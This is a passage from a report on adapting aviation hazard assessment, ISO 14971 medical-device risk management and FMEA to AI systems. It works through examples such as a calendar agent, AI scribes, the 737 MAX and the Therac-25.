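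The class determined how much more work Boeing had to do. According to the Indonesian report, as quoted by AirInsight, "major" did not require a more rigorous analysis. The FAA's current ban on single failures also applies only to catastrophic conditions, so it would rule out a single sensor for a function classed as catastrophic but not for one classed as major. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators found MCAS relied too heavily on one sensor. An optimistic assumption about pilots had lowered the class, which made it less likely that anyone would discover the problem.

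The method was only partly at fault. Jeffrey Guzzetti, a former head of accident investigation at the FAA, told the Los Angeles Times that the report confirmed that Boeing had failed to ensure a safe design and that FAA oversight was inadequate. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* includes sections titled "A Plan to Downplay MCAS" and "Fragmented Oversight of MCAS". Better oversight might have caught the mistake, but only if a reviewer had questioned Boeing's assumptions about pilots.

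Boeing's assessment was very specific, covering one function on one aircraft, and Boeing had tested it with pilots. It was still wrong, because a system-specific analysis depends on its assumptions. In its 2024 guidance, the FAA makes the same point and asks applicants to justify their assumptions. Where safety depends on the crew, applicants should verify that the warnings appear and that pilots will recognise them and can reasonably be expected to act in time. The FAA still considers it infeasible to put a probability on crew errors, and still lets applicants assume a correct response if the warnings are recognisable and the workload is not excessive. Applicants can therefore still make the assumption behind the MCAS classification, but they now need better evidence for it.

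### One function of the calendar agent

The table below applies the method to "notify attendees of a change". The time left before the meeting replaces the flight phase. Aviation's severity classes don't fit an office, so the example uses three invented ones: "low" for annoyance, "medium" for wasted time or a missed commitment, and "high" for lasting harm to someone's health, job or reputation.

| Guide word | What happens | When it is worst | Effect | Class |
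|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost | The agent moves the meeting and tells the user that it could not send the email | Minutes before the start | Some attendees go to the old slot before the user can reach them | Medium |
| Wrong | The email gives the wrong day | Attendees are booking travel | They pay for a useless journey | Medium |
| Wrong | The email mentions the user's medical appointment | The user's manager is an attendee | The manager learns about the treatment | High |
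| Unintended | The agent announces a change that it has not made | Minutes before the start | Attendees stay away from a meeting that goes ahead | Medium |
| Late | The email arrives an hour after the change | Attendees are planning their day | They have to rearrange it again | Low |
| Undetected | The email tool reports success but sends nothing | The meeting is a job interview | The candidate misses it, and the user thinks that they lost interest | High |

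The method reveals a serious case that the story of the leaked appointment would not reveal, in which an email fails to send but the tool reports success. A failed email is a nuisance if the user knows about it, because they can phone instead, but in this case nobody knows there is anything to correct. Aviation treats the loss of a warning as a failure condition in its own right, classed as "major" unless the applicant can show otherwise. An agent's confirmation messages deserve similar attention.

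Suppose the office sets a target of one "high" event in 100,000 notifications. At 200 notifications a week, the volume in the earlier example, that is about one every ten years. If the model leaks a private detail in 1 of 1,000 emails and a filter misses 1 in 100 leaks, the agent just meets the target, provided the two failures are independent. If the filter instead misses 1 in 10, perhaps because neither the model nor the filter recognises a clinic's name as medical, a leak will get past the filter about once a year.

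The office might have the user approve every email as a second safeguard. Given what happened with the 737 MAX, it should be wary of assuming that the user will notice a leak. A realistic test would have the user approve the email on a phone, between meetings, with several other proposals waiting. Showing them a single email and asking whether it contains anything private would be a much easier test, like Boeing's simulator tests.

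The leak is in the table only because the agent's description already listed privacy among the things people value. The leaking email fulfils the function as written, so an analyst looking only for ways notification could go wrong might never add that row. Functional hazard assessment is good at finding departures from what a function should do, but it depends on someone having fully stated what the function should do.

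### What carries over to AI

The method's main advantage for AI is that the analyst does not need to understand how the model works internally. The FAA makes this point about a system that predicts windshear, a sudden change in wind that is dangerous near the ground. The system's software may be complex, but its possible failures are false alerts, misleading information and loss of the ability to predict. An analyst can treat a neural network the same way, by asking what happens if its output is missing, wrong or late.

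This works less well when nobody can state the right output. A team can say exactly when a thrust reverser should deploy, but "Choose a solution to the conflict" has several reasonable answers, and sensible people could disagree about whether moving the meeting with Bob was a mistake. Aviation has a similar problem with machine learning. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) noted that requirements may not fully describe the behaviour of systems that learn from data. A team can partly address this by listing outcomes that would certainly be wrong, such as moving a medical appointment without asking.

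Aviation's probability targets carry over to AI least well. Even in aviation, component failure data are usually too imprecise for accurate estimates, so the FAA allows a calculated figure to exceed the target for hazardous or catastrophic conditions by a factor of about three. AI developers don't have failure-rate data even that good, and an update to the model can make old measurements obsolete. (Makers of medical devices have ways to handle likelihood when data are poor.) A model's mistakes also resemble design errors more than failures of worn parts, and the FAA controls design errors in complex systems mainly through careful development rather than a failure rate.

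A team assessing an AI system can still match its effort to the severity of each failure. For the calendar agent, the undetected failure and the leak would get the most testing and the tightest limits on tools, while a late email might need only a quick check. The team can also follow the FAA's advice on novel systems, which is to build in extra caution where data are lacking, then use experience in service to decide whether to relax it. The office could start by requiring approval for every email and drop the requirement for internal meetings if a few months of records justified it.

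### Aviation's own rules for AI

Aviation has not finished adapting its development rules to machine learning. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019. Its first work was a gap analysis, SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, which explains how and why developers could not reliably use the existing standards for AI. The committee's main project is a standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, for developing and assuring aircraft systems that use machine learning.

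The standard is late. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft from 1 August to mid-September 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the committee's slides for an FAA meeting on AI that August, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists ED-324 as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. Companion documents, including one on reinforcement learning (training a system by trial and error), should follow by mid-2027.

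EASA has gone further than the standards bodies in publishing guidance, though much of it is also provisional. In November 2025, it proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in response to the EU AI Act. On its consultation page, EASA describes them as a framework that could later extend to other areas of aviation. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026, but EASA's September 2026 conference paper mentions only the first.

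Alongside the proposed rules, EASA issues concept papers with technical guidance. It published the latest draft in June 2026 and took comments until 12 August (EASA, 2026). The draft adds guidance on reinforcement learning and on systems that operate without a person present. Applicants do not have to wait for the final rules, because EASA already applies its first two concept papers to individual certification projects through special conditions. EASA is at an earlier stage with large language models, which it listed among the emerging technologies for discussion at an event in September 2026.

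The FAA's 2024 guidance covers the safety of aircraft systems in general and refers developers to the existing standard DO-178 for software. A company that wants to put machine learning in an American airliner can use that guidance to classify the hazards, but the joint standard on how rigorously to develop the learned part is still a draft.

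## Working from use, as medical-device makers do

Functional hazard assessment can only find failures of functions already listed. Makers of medical devices begin a step earlier, with who will use a device, on whom, where and for what purpose. They follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. Under the companion guidance from ISO (2020), a maker first describes the intended use and foreseeable misuse, then identifies the device characteristics that affect safety, then works out the situations in which someone could get hurt, and finally estimates the risk of each.

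The description of use covers the illness, the patients, the user and the surroundings. A drug pump that is safe in intensive care, where a nurse can hear its alarm, may be dangerous in a home where everyone is asleep.

Misuse includes slips, mistakes and deliberate use for some other purpose, as long as the maker could predict it. In ISO's example, the maker of a single-use device prints a warning against reusing it. Usability tests show that people understand the warning but that some will probably reuse the device anyway. The maker then has to analyse the risks of reuse, and may have to change something other than the warning.

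One predictable misuse of the calendar agent is putting medication reminders in the calendar. If a reminder to take a tablet at 1 pm clashes with a lunch meeting, the agent moves it to 4 pm. With some medicines the delay would not matter, but with others it could make the user ill. As with the leaking email, an analysis of the agent's functions could easily miss this case, because the agent has resolved the conflict as intended.

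### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines a "hazard" as a potential source of harm, such as electricity, bacteria or a sharp edge. A "hazardous situation" arises when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Earlier sections of this report use "hazard" in a sense closer to the standard's "hazardous situation" than to its "hazard".

A sequence of events leads from the source to the exposure. The standard requires makers to consider the reasonably foreseeable sequences for each hazard, according to Medical Device HQ's *Medical device software risk management and IEC 62304 terminology*. The first row below is ISO's example, and the others apply the same chain to AI systems.

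| Source of harm | Sequence of events | Hazardous situation | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mains electricity | Insulation cracks and exposes a wire; the user switches the device on, then opens its cover | The user is exposed to 220 volts | Electric shock |
| A drug to which a patient is allergic | An AI-drafted summary omits the allergy; the clinician does not notice | Staff rely on a summary without the allergy | Allergic reaction |
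| Private details in a calendar | A medical appointment clashes with a meeting; the agent mentions it in an email; the user approves without reading | Colleagues have the email | They learn about the treatment |
| A medicine that the user must take on time | The reminder clashes with a meeting; the agent moves it | The user has not taken the medicine | Illness |

A hazardous situation can arise without anything breaking. ISO points out that a defibrillator gives the patient an electric shock as part of its normal operation. The last row of the table describes a similar case, in which the agent does what its designers intended.

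This vocabulary is hard to apply to software. The Johner Institute, a consultancy, gives the example of a program that displays the wrong medication because of a bug. The bug, the display and the medication all meet the standard's definition of a hazard, and the institute reports that companies regularly argue at length over which to choose. In its guidance on medical software, BSI, the British standards body, treats software as a contributor to hazardous situations, not as a hazard in itself. It tells analysts to find the sequences of events, and then the points at which something could interrupt them. For the omitted allergy, those points include the drafting of the summary, the clinician's review and the prescribing of a drug.

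An AI assessor who borrows the method should widen its definition of harm. ISO 14971 defines harm as injury to people's health or damage to property or the environment. ISO's guidance treats the disclosure of health information as an event that can lead to harm, rather than as harm itself, so an analyst who followed it strictly might record the leaked appointment as harmless unless it led to such injury or damage.

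### Splitting the probability in two

Makers can calculate the probability of harm as P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that the hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that the situation then causes harm. In ISO's electrical example, P1 is the product of the probabilities of the separate events, provided they are independent.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a hospital's AI system drafts 100,000 patient summaries a year. One in 2,000 omits an allergy without anyone noticing (P1), and one in 50 of those omissions injures a patient (P2). The hospital should expect 100,000 ÷ 2,000 = 50 hazardous situations and 50 ÷ 50 = 1 injury a year.

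Each safeguard changes one of these figures more than the other. If clinicians check the summaries more carefully and catch half of the omissions they now miss, P1 halves. If the pharmacy's software warns about drugs that conflict with a recorded allergy, the summaries are as wrong as before, but fewer patients receive the drug, so P2 falls. The two safeguards could prevent the same number of injuries, but more careful checking also keeps wrong summaries out of the records, where they might mislead someone years later.

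P1 and P2 also need different evidence. Reviewers can estimate P1 by comparing a random sample of signed summaries with the full records. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 1 in 2,000, they would have to check about 6,000 summaries and find no missing allergies. P2 is harder to measure because nobody can ethically leave errors in place to see what happens, so estimates usually rest on clinical judgement. A first year without injuries is weak evidence that the system is safe, because even if injuries occur independently at an average of one a year, there is about a 37 per cent chance of a year with none.

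Practitioners disagree about whether to calculate the two separately. In *Probability of Occurrence* (2023), a thread on a forum for regulatory specialists, one participant wrote that device makers have conventionally used a single probability, and asked whether that was changing. Dan O'Leary replied that nobody should ever use P1 and P2, calling the concept "pedagogical and not practical". He noted that they appear in an annex to the standard, and that the annex creates no requirements. He is right that a maker can comply without them, and an estimate made by multiplying two guesses is no better than a single guess. Writing down both is still worthwhile, because a team that records only one probability can easily confuse the chance that the model makes a mistake with the chance that a patient gets hurt.

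### When there is no failure rate

ISO's guidance distinguishes random faults from systematic ones. A random fault, such as the failure of a worn circuit, often has a probability that engineers can measure. A systematic fault comes from an error in designing, making or maintaining the device, or in its instructions. It stays hidden until a particular combination of inputs or conditions triggers a failure. One of ISO's examples is a database whose designers did not decide what should happen when it is full, so it might replace old records with new ones.

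Software bugs are systematic faults. Their frequency takes a lot of work to measure, and ISO says there is no consensus on how to estimate their probability. It advises makers to concentrate on preventing bugs, as the FAA does with design errors. Where nobody can estimate the probability of harm, makers may judge the risk by its severity alone. ISO also tells makers to set their criteria for acceptable risk before the assessment, so that the results don't influence the criteria.

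A cautious way to apply this is to assume that the software fault happens and then look at what still stands between it and the patient. The invented hospital shows the effect. Suppose that 1 in 10 patients has an allergy that matters, the model omits 1 in 20 of those allergies, and clinicians miss 1 in 10 of the omissions. Multiplying these gives the same P1 as before, 1 in 2,000. If the maker cannot defend the figure of 1 in 20, it assumes that the model omits every allergy:

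P1 = 1/10 × 1 × 1/10 = 1/100

The 100,000 summaries then produce 1,000 hazardous situations and 20 injuries a year. These figures show how much the hospital is relying on the model. They are not a forecast, because clinicians would soon notice a model that never mentioned allergies.

No hospital should accept that result, so the maker needs a safeguard that does not depend on the model. Ordinary software could copy the allergy list from the patient's record into every summary. If the copying failed in 1 of 100 cases, independently of everything else, the expected injuries would fall to 0.2 a year, even with the worst possible model. The safeguard would not cover an allergy the patient first mentioned that morning, because it would not yet be on the list. The maker has to analyse that sequence separately.

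This approach suits AI because developers can rarely justify a single error rate. A language model can give different answers to the same question. A team can count its errors on a test set, but the resulting rate applies only to inputs like those in the test. *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, notes that AI note-taking tools perform less well in multilingual and complex consultations. A clinic where half the patients need an interpreter could not rely on an average error rate from elsewhere.

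The approach also has drawbacks. Cutting the omission rate from 1 in 20 to 1 in 200 doesn't lower the estimated risk, because the assumed rate is still 1. Ranking by severity alone also gives the same priority to a fatal error that happens weekly and one that may never happen, so a team could work on the wrong one. A reasonable compromise would be to use the worst-case assumption to decide which safeguards must exist, and measured error rates to decide what to improve first.

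### The Therac-25

In the 1980s, AECL, the manufacturer of a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25, assigned a failure rate to its software. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. Leveson cautions in *Medical Devices* that only partial information exists on how AECL developed and managed the software, because nobody officially investigated the accidents.

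A sidebar to the article, *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, examines a safety analysis that AECL produced after the accidents. AECL used fault trees and gave software events a "generic failure rate" of 10⁻⁴ per hour, or one failure in 10,000 hours, which it justified by the software's past performance. The sidebar compares this to assigning the same rate to every type of failure in a car. AECL acknowledged in its report that many of the trees included a computer malfunction as a cause, so the results depended on the rate chosen for software. Wherever a software error alone was enough to cause an overdose, a rate ten times too low would have made the calculated risk from that error ten times too low as well.

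Past performance is poor evidence about systematic faults in any case, because they can stay hidden for thousands of hours.

Other parts of the analysis were more careful. When AECL considered failures one at a time, it treated any combination of software faults as a single event. If the software had caused a problem, the analysts could not count on the software to limit the damage. The sidebar calls this approach reasonable and conservative. AECL also hired a consultant to inspect the code. The consultant found no faulty paths in the functions that scanned the beam and selected its energy, but could not be confident in them because the code was complex and time was limited. AECL therefore decided to add computer-independent interlocks for both functions.

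It added no such interlocks for beam shut-off, symmetry control and dose calibration, whose code the consultant judged to be "straight-forward". The sidebar questions how any part of such a complex program could be straightforward. Code inspection is also limited because most computer-related accidents had come from errors in the software's requirements, as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander later did. Leveson and Turner note that the Therac-25 was unusual in having coding errors at all.

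AECL had already announced another independent safeguard in February 1987, a hardware circuit that detected an unsafe level of radiation and stopped the beam after one pulse. According to Leveson and Turner, it protected against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. An engineer can see that this circuit is useful without knowing how often the software fails.

Looking back after thirty years, Leveson observed in *The Therac-25* that software now often controls the remaining hardware backups. A second language model that checked the summaries would have the same weakness as the email filter discussed earlier. The allergy list copied directly from the patient's record is more like the shutdown circuit.

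### What a whole class of devices has in common

Device makers can start an analysis from an annex to ISO's guidance, which lists questions about a device's characteristics and factors to consider for each one. The guidance warns against using the questions as a checklist, because they are meant to help makers find the hazards of their own devices.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) goes further in its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, which deliver drugs and nutrients into the body. It names four hazards of the whole system: delivery errors, the wrong therapy, contamination and traumatic injury. Eight tables then list more specific hazards and their possible causes, which may be operational, environmental, electrical, mechanical, biological or chemical, or may involve the hardware, the software or how people use the pump. For example, a pump positioned much higher than the infusion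 site can let the drug flow when it should not, and a child or pet may damage a pump used at home.

Even so, the FDA presents the tables as an example of how to conduct an analysis. Makers must look for any additional hazardous situations that their device's design, users and surroundings create, and for the sequences of events that lead to each one. The FDA also recommends a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete, which a maker could hardly make by citing the FDA's tables.

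Zhang, Jones and Jetley's *A hazard analysis for a generic insulin infusion pump* (2010) covers a narrower class. The researchers, who worked at the FDA, built an abstract model of an insulin pump and collected its hazards from manufacturers, users, clinicians, standards, workshops and adverse event reports. They called the result "fairly comprehensive" and hoped it would become a reference standard for future pumps, but said it needed more input from the diabetes community. The work became part of a wider project on generic infusion pumps. The University of Pennsylvania, which hosts the project's website, says the project aims to identify hazards, causes and controls common to all such pumps, whatever their hardware or features. The FDA says manufacturers can use or adapt the project's models to check the safety of their own pumps.

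Suppose a company replaces the buttons on its insulin pump with a phone app. The FDA's table of use errors includes incorrect pump programming and lists an accidental double key press as one cause. The hazard still applies to the new pump, but that cause may not. The app could introduce other causes, such as a message that covers the dose field or a phone shared by two family members. A class analysis thus gives the company hazards to address and some causes to check. The company still has to find the causes its design introduces, trace the sequences of events that could lead to harm, judge how severe the harm would be for its patients, and show that its safeguards work.

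The boundary of the generic device also needs checking. *Insulin Pump Software Certification* describes a generic pump with a controller, a reservoir and a user interface, but excludes the tubing that connects the pump to the user. A company that also sells the tubing would have to add hazards such as leaks and blockages to its analysis.

A group of AI developers could write a similar analysis for calendar agents, since most of these agents read events, change them and send messages. Part of the FDA's table on use would apply with little change, including the entries on users who bypass the software's limits because the limits do not fit the treatment, and users who ignore warnings because the pump displays them too often. An office worker who has to approve 30 emails a day will probably stop reading them for the same reason.

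### AI scribes

AI scribes illustrate how the method might work. They record a consultation and draft the clinical note, which the clinician edits and signs. One large practice group generated more than 2.5 million notes within a year of deployment, according to *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*. At the invented error rates above, that would mean 1,250 unnoticed omissions and 25 injuries a year. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report*, from colorectal surgeons, notes that scribes that summarise medical information can count as medical devices in Britain.

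*Beyond human ears* lists the risks of AI scribes in a table by general category. Under "clinical accuracy", it gives invented examinations and omitted symptoms as examples of harm, and recommends accuracy standards and independent validation. Like the catalogue entry "privacy leakage", this entry leaves out who will read the note, what they will do as a result, and who could stop them. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* adds other errors, such as confusing when things happened and omitting relevant negatives (things the patient does not have). The table below turns four possible errors into illustrative sequences.

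| Error in the draft | What happens next | Hazardous situation | A point at which to interrupt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omits a symptom | The GP signs after a quick look; a locum sees the patient next time | The locum chooses a treatment without knowing about the symptom | The patient reads the note and can correct it |
| Invents a normal heart examination | The GP assumes that the text is right; a hospital doctor sees no need to repeat the examination | A heart problem goes undetected | The software leaves out any finding that the GP did not state or enter |
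| Turns "stopped blood thinners last month" into "takes blood thinners" | The note goes to a surgeon | The surgical team plans for the wrong medication | The software compares the note with the prescription record |
| Leaves out the allergy heading after a template update | The GP trusts the familiar layout | Staff rely on a note without allergies | The practice tests each update before using it |

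The template update in the last row is a cause outside the model. *Evaluation of Socio‐Technical Mechanisms Shaping AI Scribe Documentation Failures* suggests that such causes deserve attention. It analysed Reddit discussions and concluded that reliability depends on how a practice configures, integrates, governs and reviews the scribe, as well as on its accuracy. The posts cannot be verified, and people with problems are probably more likely to post, so the study cannot show how common these causes are. It is more useful for finding sequences of events that a laboratory team might not think of.

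Evidence on severity is mixed. In the survey of British GPs, respondents rated most errors as insignificant to moderate and a minority as significant to critical. But they could rate only the errors they had noticed, and they often corrected the notes. P1 in the example counts the errors that nobody notices, which could be more or less severe.

Existing notes also contain mistakes. The survey cites American data in which one in five patients who read their notes reported a mistake, and 40 per cent of those considered it serious. A hospital deciding whether to adopt a scribe should compare the scribe's notes with the ones it has now. The maker still has to trace the scribe's errors, because they may be of different kinds. A tired doctor might leave an examination out of the notes, but would seldom describe in detail one that never took place.

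The clinician's review is the main safeguard. *Evaluating Patient and Professional Satisfaction and Documentation Time Reduction*, a small trial of AI-written notes in primary care, describes the review as partially mitigating the risks. "Partially" seems right, because scribes are attractive for saving time, and checking every sentence against memory uses up some of the time saved. As with Boeing's assumption about pilots, a maker should test the safeguard under realistic conditions. It could insert known errors into draft notes from simulated consultations, have clinicians review the drafts at the end of a full clinic, and count how many errors they catch.

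### Guidance on machine learning

The device industry has begun to add guidance on machine learning to ISO 14971. The American standards body AAMI published the technical report TIR34971 in March 2023, according to Greenlight Guru's *Machine Learning, AI and Risk Management* (2023). On 17 June 2026, ISO published an international specification that draws on that report, ISO/TS 24971-2, *Medical devices* (2026).

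ISO (2026) states in the final draft that the specification neither replaces nor extends the requirements of ISO 14971. The specification adds causes for analysts to consider, including unrepresentative data, an opaque model and a model that keeps learning after release. Jos van Vroonhoven, who led the working group, told the software company Enzyme that poorly selected data can lead to bias. BSI also lists model drift, in which a model's performance changes over time. For example, if a hospital replaces its scanner and the new images look slightly different, an unchanged model might start to miss small tumours.

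The final draft also states that the team should include people who understand machine learning, computing platforms, testing, software validation, usability and the clinical workflow. An AI developer's own staff could probably cover the first four. Someone who knows the workflow is more likely to realise that a locum will read the note next week. Like the pump guidance, the specification combines analysis with prompts, and its annexes give examples of hazardous situations and help with identifying hazards.

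However, the specification does not apply to devices that use large language models or generative AI, so the makers of AI scribes, which are among the most visible uses of AI in medicine, cannot rely on it. They can still follow ISO 14971, and some of the specification's advice on data and drift would be sensible for any model. But they have to work out for themselves how a language model can record an examination that never took place, and what should stop that record from reaching the next doctor. For more on machine-learning devices, the final draft refers readers to guidance from the FDA and from the Canadian and British regulators.

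### Reports from use

ISO 14971 requires makers to keep collecting information after a device goes on sale. Under ISO's guidance, they should gather complaints and adverse event reports, and ask users for feedback. Light monitoring may be enough for a device with a long history and well-understood risks, while a new technology may need follow-up studies. The FDA uses data from devices on the market to check the arguments makers submitted about their pumps.

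The information goes back into the risk management file, which holds the records of the analysis. For each hazard, the file must link the analysis to the safeguards, the evidence that they work, and the remaining risk. A reviewer who receives a complaint can then find the assumption it contradicts.

Suppose the invented hospital compares 1,000 signed summaries with the full records and finds five missing allergies. The estimated P1 rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 200. Unless P2 has also changed, the hospital should now expect 500 hazardous situations and 10 injuries a year. The maker has to find out which part of the estimate was wrong. The model might be omitting more allergies than it did in testing, or the clinicians might have stopped checking. If they have stopped, every other entry in the file that relies on their review is also in doubt.

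Complaints alone would probably not have revealed the problem, because nobody had noticed these omissions. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* recommends audit logs and regular quality checks on samples of notes. The hospital should take a new sample after each update to the model.

The office with the calendar agent needs to sample the agent's emails for the same reason. Bob is unlikely to complain that an email told him too much, and the user may never find out what it contained. But someone else checking the emails against the calendar would have to read the private appointments, which would be another leak. The office could instead ask each user to review a few of their own agent's emails every month and report only how many contained something private.

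## Failure mode and effects analysis of parts and steps

In a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), a team goes through a system's parts, functions or process steps one at a time. For each one, the team asks how it could fail, what would happen as a result, and whether anyone would notice in time. *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (Barsalou, 2022) dates the idea to 1949. It first appeared in a US military standard, and Ford brought it to the car industry in the 1970s.

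### Filling in the table

The team starts by drawing a flow chart of the process, or a diagram of the design's parts and how they connect. It then lists the failure modes of each step or part, and records each one's effect, its cause, and whatever already prevents or detects it. The team scores every failure mode from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence and detectability. A higher detectability score means the failure is harder to detect, and a 10 means that nobody is likely to notice it in time. Finally, the team changes the design or process to address the worst failure modes and scores them again.

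Whether something counts as a cause, a failure mode or an effect depends on the level of the analysis. The current car industry handbook, as the trade magazine Quality Digest describes it, places the failure mode at the level under study, its effect one level up and its cause one level down. For the calendar agent's email step, the failure mode might be "draft includes a private title". The cause is that the model can see the whole calendar, and the effect is that colleagues learn about the treatment. A team that studied only the model would record the same draft as an effect, and its table would leave out what the colleagues learn.

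The simplest version of FMEA goes through physical components. Northwestern University's *Failure Modes and Effects Analysis* includes a sample table for a baby monitor, in which a manufacturing defect causes the plastic housing to break. The break exposes the electronics and may leave sharp edges. A component table for the calendar agent would be less helpful, because "the model fails" and "the email tool fails" are too vague to act on.

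In a functional FMEA, analysts consider how each element could fail to do its job. The function might be lost, degraded, intermittent, partial or unintended, categories similar to the guide words used in aviation. In a process FMEA, analysts go through the work step by step, and can include mistakes by people as well as machines. This suits the calendar agent, which reads, decides, writes and sends in a fairly regular order.

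### The calendar agent, step by step

The scores below are invented. S, O and D stand for severity, occurrence and detectability, and the last column gives their product. The example assumes the office has installed a filter for medical words.

| Step | Failure mode | Cause | Effect | Existing detection | S | O | D | S × O × D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the calendar | Reads an event in the wrong time zone | The user accepted an invitation from abroad | The agent overlooks a conflict, and the user has two meetings at once | The user may see the overlap | 5 | 3 | 4 | 60 |
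| Choose what to move | Moves the medical appointment instead of the meeting | Nothing tells the model which events it may move | The user misses a treatment | The user approves the proposal, perhaps without reading it | 9 | 2 | 5 | 90 |
| Write the email | Includes the private appointment's title | The model has the whole calendar in view | Colleagues learn about the treatment | The filter catches some titles | 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 |
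| Write the email | Gives the old meeting room | The model copies it from the first invitation | Attendees lose a few minutes | Attendees may check the calendar entry | 3 | 6 | 5 | 90 |
| Send the email | The tool reports success but sends nothing | The mail server rejects the message later | A job candidate misses an interview | None | 8 | 2 | 10 | 160 |

The time-zone row is new and came from asking how the reading step could go wrong. A single invitation from abroad would break the "one time zone" condition of use in the office's description of the agent, though the condition seemed reasonable for a company with one office. The office now has to make the agent handle time zones or hand such events back to the user.

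As with functional hazard assessment, the leak is in the table only because the agent's description already listed privacy.

### The risk priority number

The product in the last column is the risk priority number, or RPN:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

The risk priority number ranges from 1 to 1,000, and teams traditionally work down from the highest. The missed treatment (9 × 2 × 5) and the wrong room (3 × 6 × 5) both get 90, although the first could damage somebody's health and the second only wastes a few minutes. Twenty-one combinations of scores multiply to 90, with severities as low as 1 and as high as 10.

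The scores are ranks, so multiplying them doesn't produce a quantity of risk. A severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a 4 in any measurable sense. Suppose an office defines an occurrence of 3 as "once a year" and a 6 as "once a week". The weekly failure happens 52 times as often as the yearly one, but moving from 3 to 6 only doubles the RPN.

Ranking failure modes by RPN can distort priorities, as a British hospital's analysis of its lung radiotherapy service shows. *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment* (Gilmore and Rowbottom, 2021) reports 36 failure modes, which a team of oncologists, physicists and radiographers scored. The highest RPN, 400 (5 × 8 × 10), was for an unnecessary decision to coach a patient's breathing, which can enlarge the treated area. Treating the wrong patient scored only 40 (10 × 2 × 2) and did not make the top ten.

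The low score can be defended, because the hospital already checks every patient's identity and takes images before treatment, so its next hour of work might well do more good elsewhere. But if the images stopped revealing mix-ups and detectability rose from 2 to 10, the RPN for treating the wrong patient would be 200, still only half that of the coaching decision.

The scores also vary between people. Before the team met, its members separately scored an initial list of 34 failure modes. For half of these failure modes, their scores for severity, occurrence or detectability differed by more than five points on the ten-point scale. The team sensibly settled the differences by discussion, but a final RPN of 192 or 175 looks much more exact than it is.

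### Putting severity first

Gilmore and Rowbottom also tried a three-digit code. They subtracted 1 from each score and wrote the results side by side in the order severity, occurrence, detectability. Treating the wrong patient became 911 and the coaching decision 479. The same code gives 814 for the calendar agent's missed treatment and 254 for the wrong room, so the two no longer tie. But the code can be too rigid, because a failure with a severity of 10 outranks every failure with a 9, even if the first is almost impossible and the second happens weekly.

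Carmakers now use a more flexible rule called "Action Priority". Their older practice already required attention to any failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its RPN (Quality Digest, 2020). In 2019, the American industry group AIAG and its German counterpart VDA published a joint handbook that replaced the RPN with Action Priority (AIAG, 2019; VDA QMC, *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2023). SAE International's *J1739* (2021), another FMEA standard for vehicles, also introduced the method, though Barsalou notes that it still allows the RPN.

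To find an Action Priority of high, medium or low, the team looks up the three scores in a table that gives the most weight to severity, then occurrence, then detectability. Barsalou compares two failures that both have an RPN of 120. The one that could threaten someone's life but is easy to detect (10 × 6 × 2) has a high priority, while the one that is barely noticeable but hard to detect (2 × 6 × 10) has a low priority. When the priority is high, the team must act or write down a strong reason why the current measures are enough. When it is medium, the team should do one or the other, and when it is low, the team doesn't have to do either. The calendar leak, with scores of 9, 3 and 7, has a high priority.

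Action Priority doesn't necessarily mean more work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 random combinations of scores and compared the new rule with the common practice of acting on any RPN of 100 or more. Acting on high and medium priorities required about as many actions as the RPN threshold, and acting on high priorities alone required fewer. Random scores may not resemble those of a real product, so a company's result could differ.

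The weak point of this analysis for AI is a low occurrence score. In one of Barsalou's examples, a failure with a severity of 8 and an occurrence of 1 gets a low priority, however hard it is to detect. An engineer may be able to justify a 1 for a bracket that has been in service for decades, but a team that gives a language model a 1 because nobody has seen the failure yet is using the low priority to excuse itself from addressing it.

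### What radiotherapy departments learned

*Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) covers 62 studies that used hazard analysis to protect patients. Of these, 48 used FMEA and six used variants of it. FMEA's popularity owes a lot to a task group of American medical physicists, set up in 2003, whose final report in 2016 included a detailed worked example.

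The studies defined high risk differently. Six used an RPN above 100, four used one above 125, and others used the top ten entries or the top fifth of the list. Sixteen added a rule for severe failures, so many departments evidently didn't trust the RPN alone. Hindmarsh and colleagues warn against comparing RPNs between sites, because sites define their scales differently and occurrence and detectability depend on local procedures. An AI company should therefore be wary of copying scores from another company's analysis, even for the same model.

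The amount of work also varies. The British team spent about 30 hours of staff time on its 36 failure modes. Gilmore and Rowbottom cite a radiosurgery team that listed 409 failure modes and spent an estimated 258 hours. A longer list isn't necessarily more thorough, since a team can record "bad treatment plan" as one failure mode or split it into twenty.

The departments responded with new or revised procedures in 62 per cent of the studies, extra checks in 54 per cent and training in 44 per cent. Very few studies proposed redesigning the process to remove the source of an error. Most of the recommendations added to the staff's workload, although the task group had hoped to make quality assurance more efficient. Hindmarsh and colleagues suggest that adding checks is quicker than redesigning a process, and that a hospital often can't change the equipment it has bought.

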